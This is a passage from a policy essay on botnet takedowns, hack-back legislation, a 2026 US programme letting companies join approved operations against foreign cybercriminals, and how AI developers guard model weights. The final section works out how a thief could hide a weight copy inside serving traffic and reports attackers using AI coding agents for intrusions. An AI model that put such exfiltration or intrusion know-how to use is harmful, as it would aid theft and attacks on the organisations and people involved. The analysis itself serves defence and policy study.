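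In 2009 a group of volunteers used this weakness against a botnet called Conficker. Hiller (2015), a law review article on botnet takedowns, describes how they worked out which domain names it would use next and planned to buy them first. This proved too expensive, even with Microsoft's help. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, then waived fees and warned more than 100 national registries, which could block the names. Unlike a court order, this approach depended on favours that ICANN itself cautioned nobody could rely on in future.

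Microsoft's first target was Waledac, a botnet that could send an estimated 1.5 billion spam emails a day. To sue, the company had to show that Waledac had harmed it. Microsoft's *Cracking Down on Botnets* (2010) reports that Waledac made about 651 million attempts to send spam to Hotmail in less than three weeks of December 2009. Waledac had also damaged customers' copies of Windows and pushed fake security software under Microsoft's name. These harms supported claims under trademark law, the anti-spam act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as well as for trespass to chattels, an old remedy for interference with movable property. Since Microsoft did not know who the operators were, it sued 27 "John Does".

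It then asked a federal court in Virginia for an emergency order without telling the defendants, who could otherwise have moved the botnet to new domains. On 22 February 2010 the judge ordered VeriSign, which runs the registry for .com names, to lock 277 domains. The domains were offline within 48 hours.

Microsoft notified the defendants afterwards. Within another day it had served papers on the registered owners in China. It also emailed every address in the registration records and published the documents on a website. One owner, Stephen Paluck, protested that he had handed control of his domain to someone else and knew nothing about a botnet. Microsoft bought the domain from him and helped him clean his computer. The operators never came to court, but Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) says they tried to knock the company's law firm offline and threatened a researcher. In October the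 court gave Microsoft permanent ownership of 276 domains.

The infected computers still needed cleaning. In *Microsoft uses law to cripple hacker spam network* (2010), a report by the news agency AFP, a Microsoft lawyer conceded that the operation was "not a silver bullet". But infected machines keep trying to contact their old domains, so whoever controls those domains can see the machines' internet addresses and ask service providers to warn the owners. Microsoft saw no new infections after February. The number of infected addresses fell by roughly 9 percent, from nearly 64,000 in late July to about 58,000 at the end of August.

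### Why a takedown is lawful and hack back is not

In the Waledac case, a judge examined Microsoft's evidence and ordered an American company to change its own records, and Microsoft never entered the operators' computers. When Microsoft sued the operators of Rustock, another spam botnet, in 2011, the judge asked what authority a court had to give orders to companies not accused of anything. Microsoft cited the All Writs Act of 1789, which courts have also used to make telephone companies assist with wiretaps. The court also let US marshals seize Rustock's servers from American data centres under trademark law, with Microsoft's experts there to identify the right machines. Hiller cites one measurement in which Rustock's spam fell from one or two thousand emails a second to one or two.

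Later orders went further, including one that a North Carolina court issued in 2013 against Citadel, a family of more than 1,400 botnets that had cost people and businesses over half a billion dollars. Boscovich (2014), a Microsoft lawyer, said in his Senate testimony, *Taking Down Botnets*, that the order let the company redirect infected computers to its own servers and install a file on them that stopped the malware. The computers belonged to victims, so without the order Microsoft might have committed the same kind of offence as a company that hacks back.

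The FBI had been more cautious two years earlier with a botnet called Coreflood. A court allowed the FBI to send a stop command only to infected computers it reasonably believed were in the United States, and the FBI deleted the malware only if the owner agreed in writing. The operation still removed Coreflood from about 90 percent of the infected American machines.

A judge who hears only one side can make mistakes. In 2014 a court let Microsoft seize domains from No-IP, a service that lets people reach their home computers under a fixed name, because criminals were using some of them. Many of No-IP's other customers also lost service. Microsoft returned the domains a couple of days later, according to CircleID's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing on Botnet Takedowns* (2014). Dark Reading's *Senate Hearing Calls for Changes to Cybercrime Law* reports a warning at that hearing about harm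 to bystanders, mistaken targets and users' privacy. A court order reduces these dangers and makes someone answerable for the damage, but people who lose their websites may learn of the case only when the sites stop working.

The method is also strongest inside the United States. An American judge can give orders to VeriSign or a data centre in Texas, but not to a hosting company in Russia. Even in the Coreflood case, the government needed registrars in Britain, Singapore and Australia to cooperate voluntarily.

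### TrickBot, October 2020

Criminals used TrickBot, a network of more than a million infected computers, to rob bank accounts and spread ransomware (Bajak, 2020, *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet*, Associated Press). Officials feared that ransomware would lock up election systems before the American vote in November 2020. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* describes two parallel operations against TrickBot that followed. Cyber Command reportedly sent infected machines a false settings file that cut them off from their controllers. Microsoft went to court and announced its action on 12 October.

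Microsoft and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 servers TrickBot was using, then 58 of the 59 its operators tried to add. HotHardware's *Dastardly Trickbot Botnet Has Nearly Been Defeated By Microsoft* gives the total as 120 out of 128. This is the 94 percent of critical infrastructure that Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) said the company had eliminated by 18 October.

But that is a percentage of servers, and criminals can rent new ones. The operators had found 59 replacements in about a week. TechTarget's *Microsoft: 94% of Trickbot's infrastructure disabled* mentions that researchers were seeing TrickBot activity again by then. On 28 October the FBI and two other federal agencies warned hospitals of an imminent ransomware threat from criminals using TrickBot and related tools. By the following May the security firm Check Point ranked TrickBot the most common malware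 in the world.

Tom Burt, the Microsoft executive in charge, said that the purpose was to disrupt TrickBot while election activity was at its peak. Microsoft had not aimed to destroy it permanently. No ransomware attack seriously disrupted the vote. The takedown may have helped prevent one, although nobody has shown that TrickBot's customers were planning such an attack.

### Lumma Stealer, May 2025

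Lumma Stealer copies saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from infected computers. Its developer rents it to other criminals. Microsoft found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers between mid-March and mid-May 2025. On 21 May the company announced that it had seized or blocked about 2,300 domains under an order from a court in Georgia. It called these domains the backbone of Lumma's infrastructure. The Justice Department worked with Microsoft this time and seized the control panel that Lumma's customers used, while European and Japanese authorities acted against servers in their regions.

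Microsoft gave no overall percentage, so nobody can compare the damage directly with TrickBot's 94 percent, but it may have been worse. Check Point reported a message in which the developer said that police had broken into his main server, which they could not physically reach, and wiped it and its backups.

Lumma nevertheless recovered quickly. Trend Micro, another security firm, found that the number of accounts it targeted was back to its usual level in June and July. The takedown also led the operators to start relying less on Cloudflare, an American company subject to court orders, and more on a Russian hosting provider.

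Exposure seems to have hurt Lumma more. Between late August and October 2025, somebody, perhaps a competitor, published the personal details of five people said to run it. Trend Micro saw Lumma's activity drop in September as customers moved to rival products such as Vidar. Lumma's developer lost business, but the switch didn't help people whose passwords were stolen with Vidar instead.

### Google's disruption unit

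In August 2025 Google announced that its threat intelligence group would set up a unit to disrupt attackers. Sandra Joyce, who leads the group, said Google wanted to find opportunities to take down campaigns in advance instead of reacting to them, and would use only legal and ethical means. She was not proposing hacking back. Google can do a good deal without it because attackers use Google's products.

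That November Google sued 25 unnamed people over Lighthouse, a kit for sending fraudulent text messages. Google said the kit had harmed more than a million people in over 120 countries, and that the service shut down within days of the lawsuit. In January 2026 Google's threat intelligence group used legal action to take down control domains for IPIDEA, a network that sold access to ordinary people's devices so that attackers' traffic would seem to come from a household. The group also changed Android's built-in protection to remove the apps involved. Google estimated that IPIDEA had lost millions of devices.

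A month later the group acted against spies it linked to China, who had broken into 53 organisations in 42 countries and hidden their commands in Google Sheets spreadsheets. Google closed their accounts and cloud projects, which required no court order, and predicted that the spies would work hard to rebuild. The reports of these successes come from Google itself, and the operations are too recent to show how long their effects will last.

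### Does disruption deter, or only interrupt?

Boscovich told the Senate that Microsoft's takedowns aimed to hurt criminals financially, both to protect users from existing botnets and to make new ones look like a bad investment. In the attacker's inequality, a takedown lowers the chance of success (p) and raises the cost of attacking (C). It deters only if the change is big enough to make attackers give up or to discourage newcomers.

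Suppose a gang earns $200,000 a week from a botnet, and a takedown stops it for three weeks and forces it to spend $100,000 on repairs. The gang loses $700,000, or about 7 percent of its annual takings of $10.4 million, which is unlikely to deter it. To wipe out those takings, Microsoft would need about fifteen such takedowns a year, or one every three and a half weeks. Even so, a single takedown gives potential victims three weeks without attacks from that gang, which can be well worth a lawsuit.

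Microsoft shut down the Waledac botnet, and by its own account nothing revived it. But in 2011 the company went back to court against Kelihos, a botnet with a similar structure. Spanish police arrested Peter Levashov, a Russian, while he was on holiday in Barcelona in 2017. When he pleaded guilty in an American court the following year, he admitted having run both botnets. He had carried on after losing Waledac and stopped when he was arrested.

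The takedowns did not noticeably discourage newcomers either. Microsoft had helped to disrupt eleven botnets by July 2014, but TrickBot appeared in 2016 and Lumma in 2022. There might have been more botnets without the takedowns, but it is impossible to tell from the figures that companies publish, because counts of servers seized and computers cleaned measure only interruption.

Some American strategists nevertheless want deterrence to centre on operations against attackers' capabilities. They think that nuclear strategy has misled people into relying on threats of punishment, and that conventional war is a better guide. An army hesitates to invade if it expects to lose its tanks before it reaches its objective. By analogy, a government should build better defences at home and also attack the servers, tools and organisations that hackers depend on, so that hackers expect to fail. Cyber Command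 already does some of this when it publishes samples of foreign malware for security firms to block, or sends teams to search allies' networks for intruders, as it did in Estonia in 2020. The approach resembles persistent engagement in practice, but it rests on a different theory, that enough disruption can change an attacker's mind.

The argument is more convincing for capabilities that are hard to replace. A tank takes months to replace, but the TrickBot operators replaced dozens of servers in days. Spies who have spent years getting into telephone companies, or who depend on a secret flaw in widely used software, have more to lose. The effect also depends on whether the owner knows he was attacked. If Cyber Command destroys a server and the owner thinks it simply broke, he will buy another one, whereas an owner who knows what happened may be discouraged, or may move to a host that is harder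 to reach, as Lumma's developer did.

### What companies can add, and what can go wrong

Companies can also help governments punish attackers. In June 2016 the security firm CrowdStrike publicly linked the break-in at the Democratic National Committee to Russian intelligence. When reporters later asked American officials for evidence, the officials could point to CrowdStrike's analysis without exposing secret sources. Evidence from companies is also useful for sanctions, which a government may have to defend before a judge who cannot see classified files.

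Companies see attacks that governments do not. IBM has reported monitoring about 70 billion security events a day in more than 130 countries. But companies are often reluctant to share what they find, because admitting to a break-in may lose them customers or bring a penalty. The credit bureau Equifax, for example, agreed to pay at least $575 million over its 2017 breach. In 2015, Congress gave companies some legal protection for sharing information, but four years later government inspectors described private participation in the official programme as minimal.

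A company's interests also differ from the public's. A security firm gains publicity by being first to name an attacker, so it has a reason to rush, and it may prefer not to name a government whose business it wants. It can also spoil a government operation it doesn't know about. In 2018 the Russian firm Kaspersky published its research on a spying campaign that was reportedly an American-led operation against terrorists. A company could likewise disrupt an investigation by taking down a server that the police are watching. Boscovich said that Microsoft tried to plan its operations to avoid this.

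Letting companies choose which attackers to disrupt also raises a moral problem, because voters can remove a government that chooses badly, but a company answers to its shareholders. Microsoft reasonably chose botnets that abused Windows and its trademarks, which gave it grounds to sue. A botnet that harmed only people whom no rich company had reason to protect might have run for longer.

### The hack-back bills

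In October 2017, Representatives Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, and Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. Graves reintroduced it in 2019. The bill would have given companies a defence against federal criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify or monitor the attacker, or to interrupt a continuing attack on their own network. Companies would have had to notify the FBI first, and could not have destroyed other people's data, recklessly caused injury or financial loss, or endangered public safety. The bill would not have protected them from lawsuits or from prosecution abroad.

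Supporters could point out, as Rosenzweig did, that the government forbade companies to defend themselves and then failed to defend them. A company that sees its files being stolen can act faster than a government that has to consult several departments. The bill would also have made it safer for companies to look inside a suspect machine and bring the evidence to the authorities, as Google's engineers had apparently done in Taiwan.

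Opponents replied that companies that struck back would hit bystanders. An attacker could even route an attack through a hospital, hoping the victim would strike the hospital. A dishonest company could stage an attack on itself from a competitor's server to justify searching the competitor's files. If the attacker was a foreign intelligence service, it might retaliate, leaving the company's government to resolve a conflict the company had started.

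The bill's safeguards would have reduced some of these risks. The ban on reckless damage would have discouraged the most careless companies, and notifying the FBI would have helped prevent collisions with police work. But the FBI only had to acknowledge the notice, and no judge would have examined the evidence beforehand, as a judge did in the Waledac case. Even that review does not always prevent mistakes, as the No-IP case shows.

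Hacking back would have helped most against servers in countries such as Russia, which American court orders cannot reach, but companies that broke into those servers would also have run the greatest risk of reprisal. Deleting stolen files would often have achieved little, since the thief may have copied them to another server. The case for hacking back to identify attackers was stronger, because looking at files does less damage than deleting them. Neither bill came to a vote, even in committee. The presidential memorandum of August 2026 eventually loosened the legal limits on companies.

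## The 2026 American programme that lets companies attack foreign criminals

In December 2025, *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025), a Bloomberg News story republished by Insurance Journal, described a draft of the administration's new cyber strategy. The White House wanted companies to help it go after state-sponsored hackers as well as criminals, and to impose consequences on foreign adversaries that broke into critical infrastructure and telecommunications networks, as Salt Typhoon had. The programme that President Trump created eight months later lets companies take part in intrusions, but only against criminals.

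### From the March strategy to the August memorandum

The final strategy, published in March 2026, included a promise to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks", as quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, pointed out that the strategy gave few details of the incentives. It was also unclear what companies would do to earn them. "Disrupt" could mean more lawsuits like those Microsoft had used against criminal networks since 2010, or it could mean breaking into foreign computers.

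Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, soon ruled out the second reading. According to CyberScoop, he said he wanted companies to tell the government about the threats they saw so that it could act, and that he was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns.

On 6 March Trump also signed Executive Order 14390, which dealt only with crime. Orrick's *White House releases cybercrime executive order and strategy document* (2026) reports that the order required agencies to review how they fought cybercrime by transnational criminal organisations and submit a plan to improve. According to the order, ransomware, phishing, fraud and extortion are often the work of criminal organisations supported by foreign states.

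Contractors meanwhile prepared for a larger role. Defense One (2026) found that many of them backed the government's plans but were unsure where defence ended and offence began. Some executives correctly predicted that the government would hire companies to support its operations. *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), a memorandum Trump signed on 12 August, ordered officials to set up such a programme. This went against the assurance Cairncross had given five months earlier.

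### From proposal to approval

The National Coordination Center, a law enforcement body that Trump created in January 2025 through an order on immigration, is to run the programme. Two executive directors oversee it, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Neither Cyber Command nor the National Security Agency is in charge, although both have far more experience of breaking into foreign networks.

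To join, an American company must pass a vetting of its technical skill, its record in such operations, its premises and its staff. It then signs a contract with one of the two departments. The department may require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks the contract. Losing $1 million would matter little to Google, but a start-up with a dozen employees might not be able to tie up that much money. The White House memorandum nevertheless calls for rules that let small, specialised companies take part.

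Suppose a gang locks the files of a hospital chain and demands a ransom. The chain may make a commercial agreement with a participating company and hand over its records of the attack. The company traces the gang to a server in another country and submits a standard form to the center, proposing to wipe the server. Officials must then decide whether the gang is a permitted target and check that no other agency is watching the server or using it to spy on someone. If the operation would affect an American, the Justice Department reviews whether it needs a court's permission. Both directors must review the proposal, and the company can act only with their written approval and direction.

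The directors can approve two kinds of operation. In a "Cyber Surveillance Operation", the company secretly enters a computer without the owner's permission to collect information, which may include information for a later attack. It may tamper with the system slightly to get in or stay hidden. In a "Cyber Effects Operation", it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or the data on them. In the hospital example, the company might enter once to look for the keys that unlock the files and again to wipe the server.

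The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. It is unclear from the public text whether a more senior official could approve one. A company that discovers it has gone beyond its approval, for example by entering an American's computer, must stop and notify the center at once.

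The memorandum is also unclear about who would carry out the attacks. One passage refers to operations by "personnel of their respective departments", meaning government staff, but the definition of a participating company describes the company as conducting them. The White House's own summary, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), describes the private sector as helping to conduct them. If government employees carry out the attacks, the change is modest, because companies have sold American agencies tools and access for years.

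A company that hacks back acts without government authority, which is still a crime because the memorandum did not, and could not, amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If the hospital's contractor wiped the server before the approval arrived, it would commit the same offence as in 2010. Some commentators nevertheless call the programme hacking back, as the law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) does. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, called the programme the government's largest step ever towards corporations hacking back on behalf of the United States.

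The programme is in some ways stricter than the hack-back bills of 2017 and 2019, which would have required a company only to notify the FBI. But it also goes further, because the bills covered companies defending their own networks, whereas a participating company can make a business of attacking those who attack others.

### Who counts as a target

A permitted target is a foreign group that commits "cyber-enabled crime" against the American government, Americans or American interests. The group must not be one of a foreign government's own institutions, and it must not be "wholly operated" on such a government's orders. Officials are to assume that a group meets both conditions unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

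The officers of Unit 61398 belonged to China's army, so the definition excludes them. It should also exclude the North Korean hackers who rob banks for their government, even though bank robbery is an ordinary crime.

The word "wholly" makes a large difference for groups that work partly for a state. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026) gives the example of Evil Corp, a Russian gang. The US Treasury says that the gang's alleged leader, Maksim Yakubets, worked for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and carried out projects for the Russian state while his gang stole for profit. A government directs only some of such a group's operations, so the group appears to be a permitted target. The same reasoning would apply to a gang that the FSB protects from arrest but allows to choose its own victims.

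In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Nikita Shah and Emily Harding say the memorandum expressly forbids attacks on groups associated with a state. The memorandum's wording is less strict. Being associated with a state, or receiving its money or protection, does not exclude a group. A group is excluded only if there is clear intelligence that it is part of a government or completely directed by one.

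This presumption matters because proof often comes late or never. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told Defense One that it is often impossible to establish a hacking group's exact relationship with the Russian government. If officials had to prove that a gang was independent, they could approve few operations against Russians, but under the memorandum they can go ahead when they don't know whether it is.

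The definition is also loose because the memorandum does not define "cyber-enabled crime". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists economic espionage, ransomware, phishing and impersonation scams as examples. The administration also counts Mexican drug cartels as transnational criminal organisations, and Shah and Harding note that cartels have used spyware and malware. It is less clear whether the term covers a foreign company that copies an American AI model.

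The memorandum still leaves the punishment of foreign states to the government. If China's Ministry of State Security steals from an American company, the government can respond with sanctions, charges or Cyber Command, but a participating company may not break into the ministry's servers. Even against criminals, a company can only propose an operation, and the government decides whether to carry it out. These operations mainly disrupt gangs. They can lower a gang's chance of success (p) and raise its costs (C), as Microsoft's takedowns did, but they don't directly change the chance (q) or size (S) of the punishment that a foreign government expects.

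They could still indirectly hurt a government that relies on criminals. Daniel suggested using the definition to "call the Russians' bluff". If the United States attacks a gang that it presumes to be independent, Moscow must either accept the damage or protest and risk exposing its ties to the gang. The idea is attractive, but it is a move in American policy towards Russia, and a contractor is in no position to decide when to try it.

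### Where the programme stood in December 2026

The executive directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write the operating procedures. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that the administration was still moving to staff the programme's leadership and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies.

As of early December, the government does not appear to have published any procedures. No company seems to have announced that it has joined, and no operation has become public. But the directors could have issued the procedures in secret, because parts of them have to follow a classified annex. A participating company would also have good reasons to keep quiet.

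The directors' first report on the programme is due on 8 February 2027, 180 days after the memorandum. It goes to the president's homeland security adviser and to the national cyber director, though Cairncross will probably have left that post by then. He lost favour with the president after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026). Shah and Harding had wanted his office to develop ways to measure how well the Justice and Homeland Security Departments were supervising the programme.

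The Senate Armed Services Committee has also advanced a provision to allow contractor cyber operations, according to a headline on a website about private military companies, the same site that republished *White House Memorandum Establishes Framework for Private Sector Participation* (Statham, Melendres and Caldwell, 2026). There is no clear public record of what happened to the provision. A law would matter to companies because a later president can withdraw a memorandum with a signature, and only Congress can change the anti-hacking statute or shield contractors from lawsuits.

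### Scale, speed and a signal to states

The White House says foreign cybercriminals stole more than $20 billion from Americans in 2025. Supporters of the programme argue that the government has too few people to deal with crime on that scale. They say the largest technology companies run much of the infrastructure that criminals use and have intelligence on those criminals that rivals a state's.

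Wiping out the takings of the botnet gang in the earlier example would require about fifteen takedowns a year, which is more than Microsoft carried out against all botnets in total between 2010 and July 2014. Companies working in parallel might come much closer to that rate, and draining a gang's accounts or destroying its backups should do more damage than taking away some rented servers.

But the approvals could become a bottleneck. Fifteen takedowns a year against each of 100 gangs would make 1,500 operations, or about six every working day. Both directors would have to review each one, after other officials had checked it against the plans of the police, the military and the intelligence agencies. Under the memorandum, the center must automate parts of the process where appropriate, which might speed up the paperwork. Judging whether a gang belongs to the FSB seems harder to automate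 safely.

Steptoe, a law firm, nevertheless expects the programme to give companies a more efficient way to propose and carry out operations than today's narrow court orders. The programme could also reach places that American judges cannot, because it would let companies help with more operations like the remote wiping of Lumma Stealer's main server, including against hosts in Russia.

Shah and Harding also hope that faster and more sophisticated operations against criminals will send a signal to hostile states and perhaps help to restore American deterrence. This is the weakest part of their case, because the memorandum's programme does not apply to Chinese or Russian intelligence officers. Those officers may conclude that the United States is building a private industry that it could later turn on their own services, and that might worry them a little. But Washington's decision to halt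 sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security is more direct evidence of what the United States will do to a state.

The programme may be more useful for increasing the supply of hacking tools and skills. Shah and Harding think that US government procurement shuts out small firms, whereas China has built a large network of private suppliers. Regular work for start-ups could help the United States catch up, whether or not the programme deters attacks.

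### Liability, mistakes and reprisals

Companies worry first about whether taking part is legal. The memorandum describes the programme's operations as part of "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations carried out by Federal law enforcement", which closely follows the wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exemption for police and intelligence agencies. A company with written approval would therefore have a good defence against prosecution in the United States.

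The memorandum does not protect companies from lawsuits, and an American official's approval is no defence in a foreign court. An engineer who helped to wipe a server in Germany might have to avoid travelling there, much as the Chinese officers of Unit 61398 avoid the United States. Defense One notes that the public text also does not specify who would be responsible if a company followed an approved plan based on wrong intelligence.

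Shah and Harding propose that Congress give participants blanket legal protection at first and reconsider it after a year. This would reassure companies, but an innocent person whose server they destroyed might have nobody to sue. It would be fairer for the government to promise to pay for damage from the operations it approves, since it makes the final decision.

Innocent people are likely to suffer some damage. Justin Sherman, who runs a Washington research firm, thinks the United States should do more against Russian hackers, but he told Defense One that with incomplete information "you're bound to get it wrong some of the time". Companies lack the government's secret intelligence, and the government can share only part of it. Shah and Harding suggest that officials draw up a list of approved targets and give participants the intelligence behind it. They warn that working out a group's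 ties to a state can take months, and the chance to act may be gone by then.

A list would help identify the criminals, but it would not show which machines are theirs and which they have hijacked. The memorandum's rule for stopping an operation that goes wrong gives only American examples: an American person, a system in the United States, or a system that an American controls. The procedures could extend the same care to a clinic in Brazil whose computer a gang has taken over, but the memorandum does not specifically require this.

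Companies that take part also risk retaliation. *When Companies Become Cyber Combatants* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, warns that it could come from criminals and states. Microsoft's lawyers had already learned of this danger from the Waledac case. It would be worse with cartels, and companies have told officials that they fear for their staff. Shah and Harding want the Justice Department and the FBI to have plans ready to protect employees.

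Secrecy would offer companies some protection, but as Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, told Defense One, they could "paint the target on themselves" if their role became public, and an adversary could expose them deliberately. Large companies with offices and customers all over the world have the most to lose. If they leave the work to specialist contractors, the programme will lose much of the scale its supporters expect.

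A mistake could also cause a confrontation between governments. Daniel warned of much more serious consequences if a company attacking a gang accidentally hit undercover officers of the Russian security services. The ban on operations that amount to a use of force does not remove this danger, because the ban depends on what an operation does, not how Moscow interprets it. Coordination with the State Department should help more, since diplomats can object to a target before a company attacks it.

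Their objections will sometimes protect criminals. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth briefly paused Cyber Command's operations against Russia while the administration pursued talks on Ukraine. Painter expects that similar talks could affect decisions in the new programme. A Russian gang's risk of attack would then depend on American diplomacy, as Chinese hackers' risk of sanctions already does.

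Shah and Harding advise starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This seems sensible because the government can return money seized by mistake, and emptying a wallet does not shut down a hospital whose computers a gang has hijacked.

### Pay, and the comparison with privateers

The government could pay companies a fee for each operation, but that would reward them for finding as many targets as possible. Victims could pay instead, since the memorandum allows commercial agreements between participants and other companies. Participants might then put most of their effort into pursuing gangs that rob large firms, and less into pursuing those that defraud pensioners. Participants must disclose these agreements to the center, so its directors would know who was paying for a proposal, but they could approve only operations that companies chose to propose.

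A third possibility is to let companies keep part of the money they seize, which is how privateers earned their living. Governments gave these private shipowners a licence, called a letter of marque, to attack enemy ships and capture their cargo. The US Constitution lets Congress issue such letters, and some American policymakers have debated "cyber letters of marque" for companies that fight hackers.

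Like participating companies, privateers were private businesses that supplied a government with force it could not afford to maintain, and they commonly had to post a bond against misconduct. But a privateer with a letter of marque could sail for months and choose which enemy ships to attack. A participating company needs written approval for every operation and works under the government's legal authority rather than its own licence. Privateers also usually attacked a hostile country's trade in wartime, while the programme bars attacks on people working for hostile states. A participating company is closer to an ordinary defence contractor, at least as long as it cannot keep what it captures.

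Privateers were under tighter control in one respect. They normally had to take a captured ship to a prize court before selling it, and the owner could argue there that the capture was unlawful. The memorandum provides no such hearing for a foreigner whose server a company has wiped by mistake.

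## How well AI companies can protect their own models

Since the August 2026 programme excludes foreign intelligence services, an AI developer whose models a state wants can do little except lower p and raise C. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes months and a great deal of money to train, but its weights fit on a few hard drives that are easy to carry away. A thief who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards.

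### What guarding the weights involves

Few employees need direct access to a model's weights, because researchers can query the model, or even train it further, through tools that don't expose the file. Anthropic's history of its safety policy (2026) lists the controls it was planning in October 2024. Staff who wanted access to weights would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. A second engineer would review changes to the software the company runs, so that nobody could secretly add code that copied the weights elsewhere. Anthropic also planned to put fake weights on its network. Nobody would have a legitimate reason to open them, so anyone who did would probably be an intruder.

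Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. An intruder who controls the machine can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is a partial remedy. The processor keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read, and it receives the key only after proving which software it is running. The technique is not yet routine for frontier models. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and research, who ranked it fourth among the most important things still to do. A tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights came eighth. (Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from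 their recommendations.)

The large size of a model's weights makes them easier to protect. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second. If the company capped outgoing traffic at a megabyte a second, copying the model would take nearly twelve days, giving the company that long to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025.

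A cap on outgoing data cannot be very tight if a company serves customers, because it has to let the model's answers through. If 100,000 customers each receive 400 bytes of text a second, legitimate traffic is 40 megabytes a second. A thief who hid his copying by adding only 1 percent to that traffic would need 29 days to take the weights, or about half that if he first stored each weight less precisely. A cap also doesn't prevent distillation, because the rival copies the answers the company sells.

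People and suppliers are harder to control than data. Anthropic's plan included a programme for reporting suspicious behaviour by colleagues, sweeps of its offices for listening devices, and laptops bought directly from vetted manufacturers. The company also planned to scan outside software for known flaws before anyone installed it. An AI company uses thousands of pieces of such software.

### RAND's five levels

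Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND, an American research institute, in May 2024. They identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights, which fall into nine categories, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. A thief might exploit an unpatched flaw, steal a password, tamper with equipment before delivery, walk into a data centre or blackmail an engineer.

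The number of routes matters because a thief needs only one. If each of the 38 routes had an independent 1 percent chance of success, a thief who tried them all would succeed about 32 percent of the time, which is roughly the thief's p in the earlier example. To lower that to 2.5 percent, the level at which denial alone deterred him, the company would have to cut the chance on every route to about one in 1,500. Real routes are not independent, since good monitoring can catch an intruder on many of them, but one unsecured route still leaves the weights exposed.

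Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains that the RAND team sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and estimated how feasible each attack route was for each class. (Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND study.) Each security level (SL) should stop most attacks by the matching class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
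| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's researchers judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would require help from the national security agencies. They offered preliminary benchmarks for each level but did not grade any particular company.

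The budgets in the table can serve as C in the attacker's inequality. Suppose a state values a stolen model at $5 billion and expects no punishment. A $10 million operation is worth trying if its chance of success is above 0.2 percent, while a $1 billion operation needs a chance above 20 percent. Reaching SL4 therefore helps a developer considerably, even though it cannot keep out the most determined state, because that state must then mount a much rarer and more expensive kind of operation. Delay also protects a frontier model more than it protected Westinghouse's designs, because the model may have better rivals within months, so a theft that takes an extra year yields a much less valuable file.

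The 2024 budgets are probably too high now, because AI agents do much of the work that RAND assigned to people. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that a single Chinese-speaking hacker used agents to break into more than 100 business websites in several weeks. Those targets were much easier to attack than an AI developer. But if two people can now do the work of ten, a company whose security was built to SL3 in 2024 may no longer stop all the attackers that level was meant to stop.

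RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends its earlier scheme for protecting model weights to the methods and design tricks that make models better. It lists 44 routes of attack and sets out five security levels of its own. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. RAND thinks most frontier developers may already take the measures required at the lower levels, since these resemble good practice in any industry. No outsider appears to have published a test that places a leading developer on either scale.

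### Which attackers the developers promise to stop

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which attackers it does not expect to stop. Its models have had what it calls ASL-3 protection since May 2025. Under the policy then in force, this standard was meant to protect against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and states that attack many targets at once, but not states that specifically target Anthropic with new techniques. Anthropic had explicitly excluded only those insiders who were highly sophisticated and recruited by a state, but eight days before it first applied the standard, it excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders working for a state. Since RAND's SL3 covers insiders, ASL-3 seems to fall somewhat short of it.

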